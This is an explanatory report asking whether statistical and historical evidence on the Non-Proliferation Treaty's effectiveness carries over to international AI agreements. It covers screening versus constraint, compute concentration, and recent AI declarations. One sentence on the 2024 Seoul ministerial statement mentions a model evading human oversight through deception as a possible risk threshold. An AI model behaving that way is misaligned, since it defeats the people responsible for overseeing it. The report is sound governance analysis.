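# What evidence on nuclear treaty effectiveness implies for international AI agreements

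## What did the nuclear treaty ask of states, and what would an AI agreement ask?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a 1968 agreement meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It allows five members to keep their nuclear weapons and requires all others to renounce such weapons and accept inspections. Nearly every country belongs to it, and people who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the treaty, or the agency that carries out the inspections, as a model.

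The nuclear treaty's value as a model for an AI agreement depends partly on whether the treaty changed what its members did, which scholars dispute. It also depends on whether an AI agreement would require similar things of similar states.

### The terms

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. It defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons.

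| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | May keep their own, but must not transfer them to anyone or help other states make them | Must not make, receive or otherwise acquire them |
| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it at home | Must accept it on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Nuclear exports (Article III) | May supply other states only where inspection applies | Same duty |
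| Peaceful technology (Article IV) | Right to develop it, duty to help share it | Same right and duty |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate "in good faith" | Same duty |
| Withdrawal (Article X) | Three months' notice, with reasons | Same right |

Under the inspection system, called safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of a country's uranium and plutonium and sends inspectors to check them, to detect any diversion to weapons. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the country declares which materials and sites it has. A country could therefore leave some out, and in the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. The agency then wrote stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, which give inspectors wider access but are voluntary. Carl Robichaud, a funder of nuclear security work, described this history in the magazine Asterisk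 in 2023 and wrote that 140 states had accepted the protocol.

In return for renouncing nuclear weapons, the non-nuclear members got two promises. Article IV gives them an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology. In practice this can include plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, so a member may lawfully come very close to having a weapon. Article VI promises negotiations on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no timetable or measure of progress.

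Leaving the treaty is easy, at least on paper. A state decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, notifies the other members and the UN Security Council, and waits three months. The treaty sets no penalty for violations. Amending it is much harder than leaving it, because any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states. The 1967 dividing line is therefore more or less permanent.

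### The record

Almost every state has joined the treaty. It officially has 191 parties, or 190 without North Korea, whose status is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as the four states that never joined. South Sudan, a very young state, is the only one of the four without a nuclear weapons programme, according to the think tank BASIC (2018). To join, the other three would first have to disarm, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991.

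Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five the treaty recognises, three that never joined it, and North Korea. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts their combined total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty. It announced its exit on 10 January 2003, effective the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993 before suspending that earlier withdrawal. Some members still regard it as bound by the treaty. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Iran could also leave. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that members of Iran's parliament were discussing withdrawal.

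The treaty's members meet roughly every five years to review how it is working. The 2026 Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed outcome, as had the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to the members because he saw no consensus. Much of the dispute was over a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

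After the review conference failed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that states were still bound by their obligations. The drafting is more useful than the collapse for a comparison with AI. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their many disagreements, worked together to remove commitments to specific disarmament steps. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the draft had lost by its fourth revision: no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to the last US-Russian arms treaty, and moratoriums on producing bomb material. A line on keeping human control over nuclear weapons was also cut, and Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concluded that the conference had failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons at all.

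### What there is to control in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, and most of it is in large data centres. The finished weights are stored in a computer file that can be copied.

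The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, puts investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Private firms spend most of the AI money, for commercial reasons. A government that signed an AI treaty would therefore be promising to restrain companies, whereas in 1968 governments controlled the weapons they were bargaining over.

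Leaders are states whose firms build frontier AI, most obviously the United States and China. Followers are states that could build it later with effort. Racing means developing frontier AI faster, or with less caution, to stay ahead of a rival or catch up with one. Both leaders and followers can race, but a treaty that stops one from racing would not necessarily stop the other.

### Three kinds of AI agreement

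Proposals for "an AI treaty" cover at least three different things, and they differ most in who has to give something up.

In a limitation agreement, the leaders restrict their own AI development. The most detailed example is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), where superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intelligence. A coalition of states would restrict research that advances frontier AI. Narrow systems built for particular beneficial purposes would stay legal, as would medium-scale training with approved methods, and inspectors would check that developers used those methods. The restrictions would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. One suggested test is years of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. A follow-up paper,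 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), adds that states might also have to prohibit work that would keep inspectors from detecting violations, such as methods for spreading one training run across many sites. The drafters concede that their methods leave a large gap, because they are meant to detect secret violations and would not prevent a state from openly breaking the agreement.

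A non-proliferation agreement keeps a capability from spreading to states or groups that lack it. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is one such proposal, named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes its three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, above all chips, to states outside the agreement. Sharing benefits closely resembles Article IV of the NPT, and restricting supply closely resembles Article III. The commitment to regulate at home goes further than the NPT, because it would put duties on developers in the leading AI states, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states accepted no inspection of their own nuclear programmes under the treaty.

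The least demanding kind of AI agreement would set shared safety standards. States would agree on how developers should build and test powerful systems, and would tell one another when something goes wrong, but nobody would have to stop building these systems or go without them. Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), among others, have proposed international institutions to set AI safety standards and monitor compliance. Ortega (2025) offers a model for incident reporting that, as Hatz reports, borrows from nuclear power and aviation and suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Ortega had domestic regulation in mind. An international version would need governments to agree on the list of events and share reports that might embarrass their own firms.

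Real proposals mix these elements, as O'Keefe's does. The distinction matters all the same, because the nuclear evidence divides along it.

**Evidence about the NPT bears mainly on non-proliferation agreements.** The treaty placed nearly all its demands on states without the bomb. The five states that had it kept their arsenals and went on building. By Robichaud's count, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, two decades after the NPT came into force. China, also a party to the treaty, now has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, by SIPRI's estimate. If the NPT were the reason every non-nuclear member had not pursued nuclear weapons, that would be good evidence that leading states can keep a dangerous capability from others, but almost no evidence that they can restrain themselves.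 Likewise, rivals might still be able to limit each other even if the NPT turned out to have done nothing.

The better evidence on limitation agreements comes from the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the later START agreements on long-range weapons. Under these treaties, each side gave up or capped weapons it possessed and checked that the other did the same. Their record is also mixed. New START, the last of the series, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The closest nuclear equivalent to shared safety standards is the regulation of power stations, and neither kind of treaty provides much evidence about that.

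"An NPT for AI" is a poor model for ending a race between the United States and China, because the NPT did not end the equivalent nuclear race. Failing to restrain the leading powers can also weaken other states' commitment to a treaty. Non-nuclear members have complained for decades that the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain, and Nakamitsu told those powers in May 2026 that it was wrong to assume others would go on honouring their non-proliferation duties regardless. An AI agreement that bound only the countries behind the leaders would invite the same complaint, probably sooner, because those countries would be giving up a technology they want for their hospitals and factories as well as their armies.

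### How scholars have used the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful despite the usual objection that AI is too different, because most of these authors do not propose copying a nuclear institution wholesale. Hatz accepts that AI is largely software, that private firms lead it, that it changes quickly, and that it has uses across the whole economy.

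Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear history, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues do when they adapt mutual assured destruction to a world in which rival states could sabotage each other's AI projects. Others try to widen the range of policies that people will take seriously by pointing out that governments in the 1940s discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body. Still others look for warnings. The Baruch Plan, the American version of that 1940s idea, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that looks similar.

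The many critiques of an "IAEA for AI" have been useful because they help explain why a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. Inspectors can count uranium but cannot easily monitor software, so researchers have turned to chips, which are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) says nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical assets that someone can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get hold of, Vermeer looks to the governance of genetic engineering instead. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable were more sceptical and doubted that models based on the IAEA would work for AI.

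Hatz's conclusion should be discounted somewhat. Her search kept only works that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so it favoured authors who already found the comparison worthwhile. The review also maps their arguments without testing whether they read nuclear history correctly, and the lessons drawn from the differences between the nuclear and AI cases depend on that history. For example, controlling chips is a promising substitute for controlling uranium only if uranium controls helped keep states from building nuclear weapons.

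## Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrain states, or record choices they had already made?

North Korea is the only state that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons and went on to build them. Three of the four states that never joined have them. But governments decided for themselves whether to join, and one that wanted the bomb had an obvious reason to stay out. Some or all of the contrast could therefore be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who chose to join and would exist even if the treaty had influenced nobody. This makes it weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks.

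A treaty screens when it separates states that would have complied anyway from those that would not. It constrains when it makes members behave differently than they would have outside it. An AI treaty that only screened would not change the course of an AI race, however many governments signed it.

### A worked example

Suppose 30 of 40 states have little interest in nuclear weapons, and each has a 2% chance of seeking them over some period. The other ten have dangerous neighbours, and each has a 50% chance. When a treaty opens for signature, all 30 uninterested states join, and so do two of the other ten, perhaps because an ally pushed them.

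If the treaty has no effect, the expected number of members seeking the bomb is 30 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6 out of 32, or 5%. The rate among the eight states outside the treaty is 50%. Members are therefore one-tenth as likely as non-members to seek the bomb, even though the treaty restrained none of them.

Now assume that the treaty halves the risk for the two reluctant members, from 50% to 25%.

| | Treaty has no effect | Treaty halves the risk for the two reluctant members |
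|---|---|---|
| Expected seekers among the 32 members | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Members' rate | 5% | 3.4% |
| Non-members' rate | 50% | 50% |
| Raw gap | 45 points | 46.6 points |

The gap between members and non-members is nearly the same in both cases, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the treaty's effect. A better test would compare the two reluctant members with the eight similar states that stayed out, where the rates are 25% and 50%. But that requires knowing which members were reluctant, and governments have strong reasons to hide their reluctance.

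Even an analyst who knew which members were reluctant would have few cases to learn from. If two such members each had a 50% chance of seeking the bomb without the treaty, there would be a 25% chance that neither sought it if the treaty did nothing, and a 56% chance if the treaty halved their risk. Seeing both abstain would favour the theory that the treaty worked, but only by about two to one.

### Pessimists and optimists

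People who doubt that the treaty mattered usually start by arguing that states joined because they had already decided against nuclear weapons. Bressler summarises their case in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), an article for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Richard Betts, for example, regards the NPT as an effect of non-proliferation, not a cause.

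Other pessimists explain differently why so few states built the bomb. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), questions experts' repeated predictions that many more states will acquire nuclear weapons. Dozens of states have long been able to build them, and Hymans attributes the small number that did mainly to how leaders understand their nation's identity, giving outside constraints much less weight. Etel Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), emphasises domestic politics, arguing that leaders who stay in power by opening their economies to trade and foreign investment have good reasons to avoid a nuclear programme. On either account, a great many states could sign a treaty that prevented little, because few of them would have built weapons without it.

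This also weakens a popular argument for the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and defenders of the NPT often compare that figure with today's nine. The comparison supports their case only if Kennedy's forecast was a fair estimate of what would have happened without a treaty, and if Hymans is right, the forecast was far too high.

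Some direct evidence of selection comes from a closely related set of treaties, nuclear-weapon-free zones. These are regional agreements that ban nuclear weapons from a whole area, such as Latin America. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied all 109 states eligible to join one. As the pessimists would expect, states were less likely to ratify if they were involved in military conflicts, which gave them a motive to build a bomb, or had nuclear-related resources, which gave them the means.

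The optimists rely more on explanations of how the treaty could work. Scott Sagan argued in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) that the NPT can strengthen domestic officials and groups who oppose a weapons programme. Xinyuan Dai, in *International Institutions and National Policies* (2007), argues more generally that even a weak international institution can give domestic groups information to use against their own government. Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), puts more weight on how the treaty influenced governments' ideas of what a respectable state should do.

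Bressler adds that inspections may deter some governments from cheating, because they raise the chance of getting caught. But nobody can observe a weapons programme that deterrence prevented. Bressler concludes that the treaty has probably restrained proliferation, or at least made it harder to do and easier to stop.

Bressler lists Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Iran among the NPT members that cheated through covert nuclear work. Their membership counts against the view that the treaty attracted only states with no interest in the bomb, but their cheating shows that joining did not stop them from pursuing it. Any search for evidence that the treaty restrained states would have to focus on reluctant members like these.

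### A treaty can do both

Political scientists have had the most detailed version of this dispute over the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Article VIII of that agreement forbids governments to restrict current-account payments, which are roughly payments for imports and other routine foreign transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

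Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the governments that accepted Article VIII may have differed from the rest in ways that no dataset records. She modeled signing and compliance in separate equations and let hidden factors influence both. She estimated the treaty's effect at about 13 points and concluded that the legal commitment had little power of its own after accounting for why states signed.

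Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty that works should be expected to screen. Ratification is burdensome, so mostly governments that intend to comply will ratify. If conditions later change unexpectedly and breaking the treaty becomes tempting, a government that has staked its reputation on complying will try harder to comply than one that never ratified. Evidence that a treaty screens states therefore does not show that it fails to constrain them.

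They also disputed the numbers. When they ran von Stein's model, the effect for countries one year past their last restriction fell from 16.4 points without the hidden factors to 12.9 with them. Selection thus explained about 3.5 points of a 14-point disagreement, and most of the rest came from other modelling choices, especially how each side handled the passage of time. They found that one of the model's variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable however much data there is. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories instead, their results were close to Simmons's original results.

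Some caution is warranted because Simmons was defending her own work. But the theoretical reply does not depend on whose estimate is right, and even von Stein's was above zero. The exchange also suggests that the nuclear evidence is probably less reliable, because nuclear weapons programmes are secret and rare, and two competent teams disagreed by a factor of two even over payment restrictions, which are public and fairly common.

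Daniel Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the NPT in a way that makes the combination easy to see. Pairs of rival states decide whether to arm. Let *z* stand for the strength of the rivalry, which sets how much a state gains by being armed when its rival is not, and *c* for the cost of building weapons. With no treaty, a state builds if *z* is greater than *c*. The treaty offers a reward *a* for joining, such as access to nuclear technology, and threatens a penalty *d* for staying out. If we set aside the possibility of cheating, a state joins when the reward and the avoided penalty together cover what it gives up:

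*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

Suppose we score how much each state wants nuclear weapons, in whole numbers. Without a treaty, states scoring 4 or more would build them. With the treaty, states scoring 4 to 7 join and stay unarmed because the terms are good enough, while states scoring 8 or more stay out and build. States scoring 3 or less also join, but they would not have built weapons anyway. An observer sees unarmed members and armed non-members, but cannot tell how many of the members would have built weapons without the treaty.

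Verdier gives examples from this range. Mexico, Ecuador and Senegal were at peace with their neighbours and would probably have given up the nuclear option for much less than the treaty offered. India, Israel and Pakistan never found the terms good enough. The treaty's terms alone were also not enough for many of the states in between, and the United States or the Soviet Union added security guarantees or threats.

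### The most careful test

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to compare members with non-members that were otherwise alike, as the worked example requires. Their data run from 1970 to 2000, and each observation covers one country in one year.

The hard part was measuring how inclined each state was to join the NPT in the first place. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated this from states' decisions on about 280 treaties. In a guest post for the *American Journal of Political Science*, Lupu compares the technique to analyzing votes in a legislature. Just as a senator's past votes reveal a good deal about how that senator will vote on the next bill, the treaties a state has joined and avoided reveal what kinds it prefers.

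They then matched country-years inside the NPT with country-years outside it that had a similar estimated chance of membership and other similar measured characteristics. For their two main questions, this left 1,658 country-years to test whether a state pursued nuclear weapons and 1,768 to test whether it acquired them. NPT membership was associated with a lower risk of both.

For a state that faces a threat and can afford a programme, the estimated risk of starting to pursue nuclear weapons is 6.65% a year outside the treaty and 1.14% a year inside it. If those rates held for ten years, about 50% of such states would start pursuing nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and about 11% inside it. These figures are not averages for all countries, most of which had neither the motive nor the means.

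Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn their findings. It would have to make two matched states' odds of having joined the treaty differ by a factor of between 3.4 and 6.7, depending on the analysis, and also strongly affect their interest in the bomb. That is a fairly demanding condition, but a leader's private wish for nuclear weapons could plausibly meet it.

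The method does not always find that treaties work. Lupu had already used it on three human rights treaties. The convention on discrimination against women appeared to improve women's rights, but the convention against torture and the covenant on civil and political rights had no significant effect on the violent abuses he measured.

### Reasons to discount the estimate

The rest of the statistical literature is divided. Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 quantitative studies of the NPT and proliferation. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Most of these studies did little to account for selection, so the count cannot settle whether the treaty restrained states, but it does show that the findings are sensitive to method.

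The treaty's estimated effect also depends on the data used, because researchers disagree about which countries had weapons programmes and when those programmes began and ended. When Fuhrmann and Lupu switched to the list compiled by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, the effect shrank. There have been so few programmes that reclassifying two or three of them can change a result. The large number of country-years is a little misleading, because thirty years without a weapons programme in one country count as thirty observations, though they may all follow from a single decision.

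Fuhrmann and Lupu found that states whose record made them likelier to join the NPT were also, if anything, likelier to seek nuclear weapons, the reverse of what the pessimists' theory predicts. Selection may have worked in the opposite direction from the one generally assumed, in which case a raw comparison would understate the treaty's effect. Or a government's general willingness to join treaties may be a poor measure of what it wants in nuclear matters, since a state can readily sign conventions on trade and the environment and still want a bomb. The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first, and if it is right, the matching did not remove the selection effect it was meant to remove.

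Bressler raises a further doubt in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* (2021). The ideal experiment would rerun history without the treaty, and the next best would assign membership at random, but neither is possible. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure from allies or for access to technology. In still others, one government joined and a later one regretted it but found that leaving would reveal its plans. All of them had reason to present themselves as uninterested, so they look alike in the data. Bressler calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's answer the most credible statistical one so far, but suspects that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", a term economists use when no realistic data could separate a cause's effect from the effects of everything that accompanies it.

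For many hesitant states, NPT membership came with a superpower's guarantee or threat, so estimates of the treaty's effect partly measure what the superpowers did. Better matching would not fix this. Some of what came with membership may even have worked against the treaty's purpose. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they received IAEA technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle (making and reprocessing reactor fuel), a kind of help the treaty promises its members. Any estimate of the NPT's effect is therefore the net effect of all these influences.

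### Starting a programme and stopping one

Most of these studies treat proliferation as a single step. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, used a multistate model, which separately estimates the chances that a state will start a programme, go from a programme to a weapon, or give up its programme. They found that the non-proliferation regime, meaning the treaty and the institutions around it, discourages states without a programme from starting one. But states that already have a programme become less likely to give it up.

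Mattiacci and Jones call the second result counterintuitive. Selection might explain it. If the regime deters less committed governments, those that start programmes anyway will be unusually determined and will rarely turn back. The regime would then affect which governments start programmes without making any of them more determined. A government might also fear that abandoning a secret programme would expose its earlier cheating. The finding does not distinguish between these explanations.

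For AI, the difference between the treaty's effects on starting and stopping weapons programs matters more than its average effect. The states that lead in AI started long ago, and their companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars. If the nuclear pattern carried over at all, an AI treaty might keep new states from entering a race but would be very unlikely to persuade the present leaders to leave one.

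### What research since 2020 adds

Jeffrey Kaplow's newer studies address different questions from Fuhrmann and Lupu's, but two of them affect how much to trust the earlier estimate. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022), Kaplow examined nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that NPT members were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. He argues that each state will keep its promise only while others keep theirs, and that the treaty's record is the best available evidence of whether they do. His book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds the same reasoning in Japan's debates about nuclear weapons and applies a version of it to the decision to join the treaty.

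This creates a problem for any comparison of members with non-members, because matching assumes that one state's membership has no effect on another state's behaviour. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build its own weapons fairly quickly but had no wish to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Verdier recounts that Erlander hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare Sweden the choice. If the NPT restrained Sweden partly by restraining West Germany, a country-by-country comparison would miss that part of its effect. The treaty could also have restrained states outside it by making their neighbours less threatening, so Fuhrmann and Lupu's figure could be too low.

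The other study, *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), is a reason for caution about applying any estimate to a later period. Kaplow built statistical models of proliferation from different periods, tested how well each predicted proliferation in the others, and found that its causes had shifted since 1945. An effect measured between 1970 and 2000, mostly during the Cold War, may not describe the NPT today, and applying it to AI agreements is an even larger extrapolation.

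### What may be carried forward

The NPT probably did restrain some hesitant states, those that had a real interest in nuclear weapons but could still have been moved by a realistic offer or threat. The best study finds a large effect, and only a strong hidden factor could explain all of it. The size of the effect is much less certain. Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures imply that the treaty cut risk by roughly five-sixths, but that estimate is too precise and probably too favourable to use as a forecast, even allowing for spillovers.

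How the treaty may have restrained states is even less certain, because inspections, reassurance about rivals and superpower pressure mostly came together. Designers of an AI agreement would need to know which of these had an effect before deciding what to leave out. The number of expected signatures is a poor guide to what such an agreement would achieve. It would be more useful to know how many governments could go either way on frontier AI, and what would sway them.

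## Would an AI treaty attract mainly states that were never going to race?

Most members of an AI treaty open to all states would almost certainly be states that were never going to race, because most of the world's 190 or so states have no prospect of building frontier AI. The NPT's members were also mainly states that were never going to race, but not all of them were. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, counts 16 states outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that have had an active weapons programme since 1968, and nine of them belonged to the treaty at some point during the programme.

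It is therefore more useful to ask whether the states that could race in AI would join, and whether joining would change what they do. So far, the United States and China have both endorsed international texts on AI, but none that would have slowed either of them down.

### Who could race

The United States and China are the leaders. The followers are harder to list, because a rich state can become one by deciding to spend the money. France, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates are plausible followers. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments at a summit it hosted in February 2025, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A generous list of followers might include 20 states. The other 170 or so may well use frontier AI, but they could not build it in the foreseeable future.

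AI compute is distributed very unevenly among states. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. An older Epoch AI estimate, for clusters of AI chips in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, with Germany, Japan and France playing marginal roles. The training of new models is probably even more concentrated. The writer Dror Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in it.

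Suppose a treaty made every member halve its compute for frontier AI, and each country's share of frontier work matched its share of all AI compute.

| Members | Share of compute covered | Cut in the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 150 states, but neither leader | At most 18% | At most 9% |
| China alone | 10% | 5% |
| The United States alone | 72% | 36% |
| The United States and China alone | 82% | 41% |

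A treaty with two members could thus do more than four times as much as a treaty with 150. The 9% is also a high estimate, because it assumes that every follower joins, and the effect would not last. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If every country except the leaders switched off all its AI chips, and the leaders' stock kept growing at that rate, the world total would return to its previous level in about two months.

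These shares show where chips are, but not always who controls them. Another Epoch AI estimate is that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they keep some of it abroad. A host country could regulate the data centres within its borders, and the United States could regulate what its companies do in other countries.

Compute shares are also a poor measure of what a non-proliferation agreement could achieve. In 1968 the states without nuclear weapons held a zero share of the world's warheads, and the NPT was meant to keep it that way. The better measure for an AI equivalent would be how much compute followers would go on to buy without the agreement, which is much harder to estimate.

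### What governments have signed

If demanding texts deter states that want to race, we would expect the leading AI states to sign only the weak ones. The main AI texts so far allow a rough test of this.

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Cooperation on understanding risks |
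| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | More of the same |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | Yes | A few joint projects |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | Nothing binding |
| Council of Europe convention, open since 2024 | 20 countries and the EU | Signed, not ratified | No | Legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

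The UK government (2023) presented the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the first AI safety summit, as a "world-first agreement" on the risks of frontier AI. States that were never going to race did not dominate its membership, but the hosts had limited attendance to about 30 countries, mostly ones with more advanced AI. The membership therefore reflects which states were invited as much as which were willing to join.

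The two Seoul texts followed in May 2024 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The ministerial statement came closest to setting a limit. Governments promised to work together on thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A threshold might also cover a model that evades human oversight through deception. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign. The statement committed governments only to develop proposals and did not require any developer to stop anything.

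The Paris statement does not fit the prediction, because the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it even though it required very little. CSIS reports that the United States disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, while the United Kingdom found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. DW (2025) reported that US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation". Both countries could have signed and kept building AI, so their politics explains the refusals better than the burden of complying does.

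A year later the United States did sign in New Delhi. Signing was easy because, according to the full text and list of endorsers from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the endorsers mostly "take note" of initiatives that the text calls voluntary. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Russia, Iran and Israel endorsed it, as did Bhutan, Fiji and the Seychelles. Even if 20 of the 90 countries were followers, another 68, or about three-quarters of the total, would have no realistic prospect of racing.

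The two leading AI states, the United States and China, have stopped backing international declarations on military AI. Both were among the roughly 60 states that backed a call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of the three texts was binding. The decline is consistent with the idea that states with large military AI programmes dislike specific commitments, though worsening relations between Washington and its allies could explain part of it.

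The only binding treaty in the table is the convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, 20 of them countries. About 15 of those countries have little prospect of building frontier AI, including Andorra, San Marino and Liechtenstein. The convention does not limit how capable an AI system may be, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

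Only the EU has ratified the convention, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted almost three months before the convention opened for signature. This is a nearly pure case of screening, because the only party to have accepted the treaty's obligations had already written most of them into its own law.

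The United States, China or both endorsed every text in the table, so the simplest version of the prediction, that leaders stay out, is wrong. But none of the texts would have made either country give up a model or a data centre, so nobody has yet seen how they would respond to one that did.

### High compliance can mean low demands

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. They were replying to scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaty promises and had attributed many of the violations to a lack of capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.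 The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating while others comply, and the stronger the punishment needed to deter it. If nearly everyone complies with a treaty that has no real enforcement, the most likely explanation is that the treaty is shallow.

Suppose three states plan AI training runs of 100, 60 and 20 units of compute. A treaty that caps runs at 120 units would get perfect compliance without changing any state's plans. A cap of 50 could get lower compliance but have more effect. If the first state cheats and runs its 100 units anyway, only two of the three comply, but the second has cut its run from 60 units to 50.

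The same treaty can require much more of some members than others. The NPT required almost nothing from a country with no enemies and no reactors, but it required a great deal from Sweden. Its overall compliance rate combines both kinds of member, and those it required little from are far more numerous.

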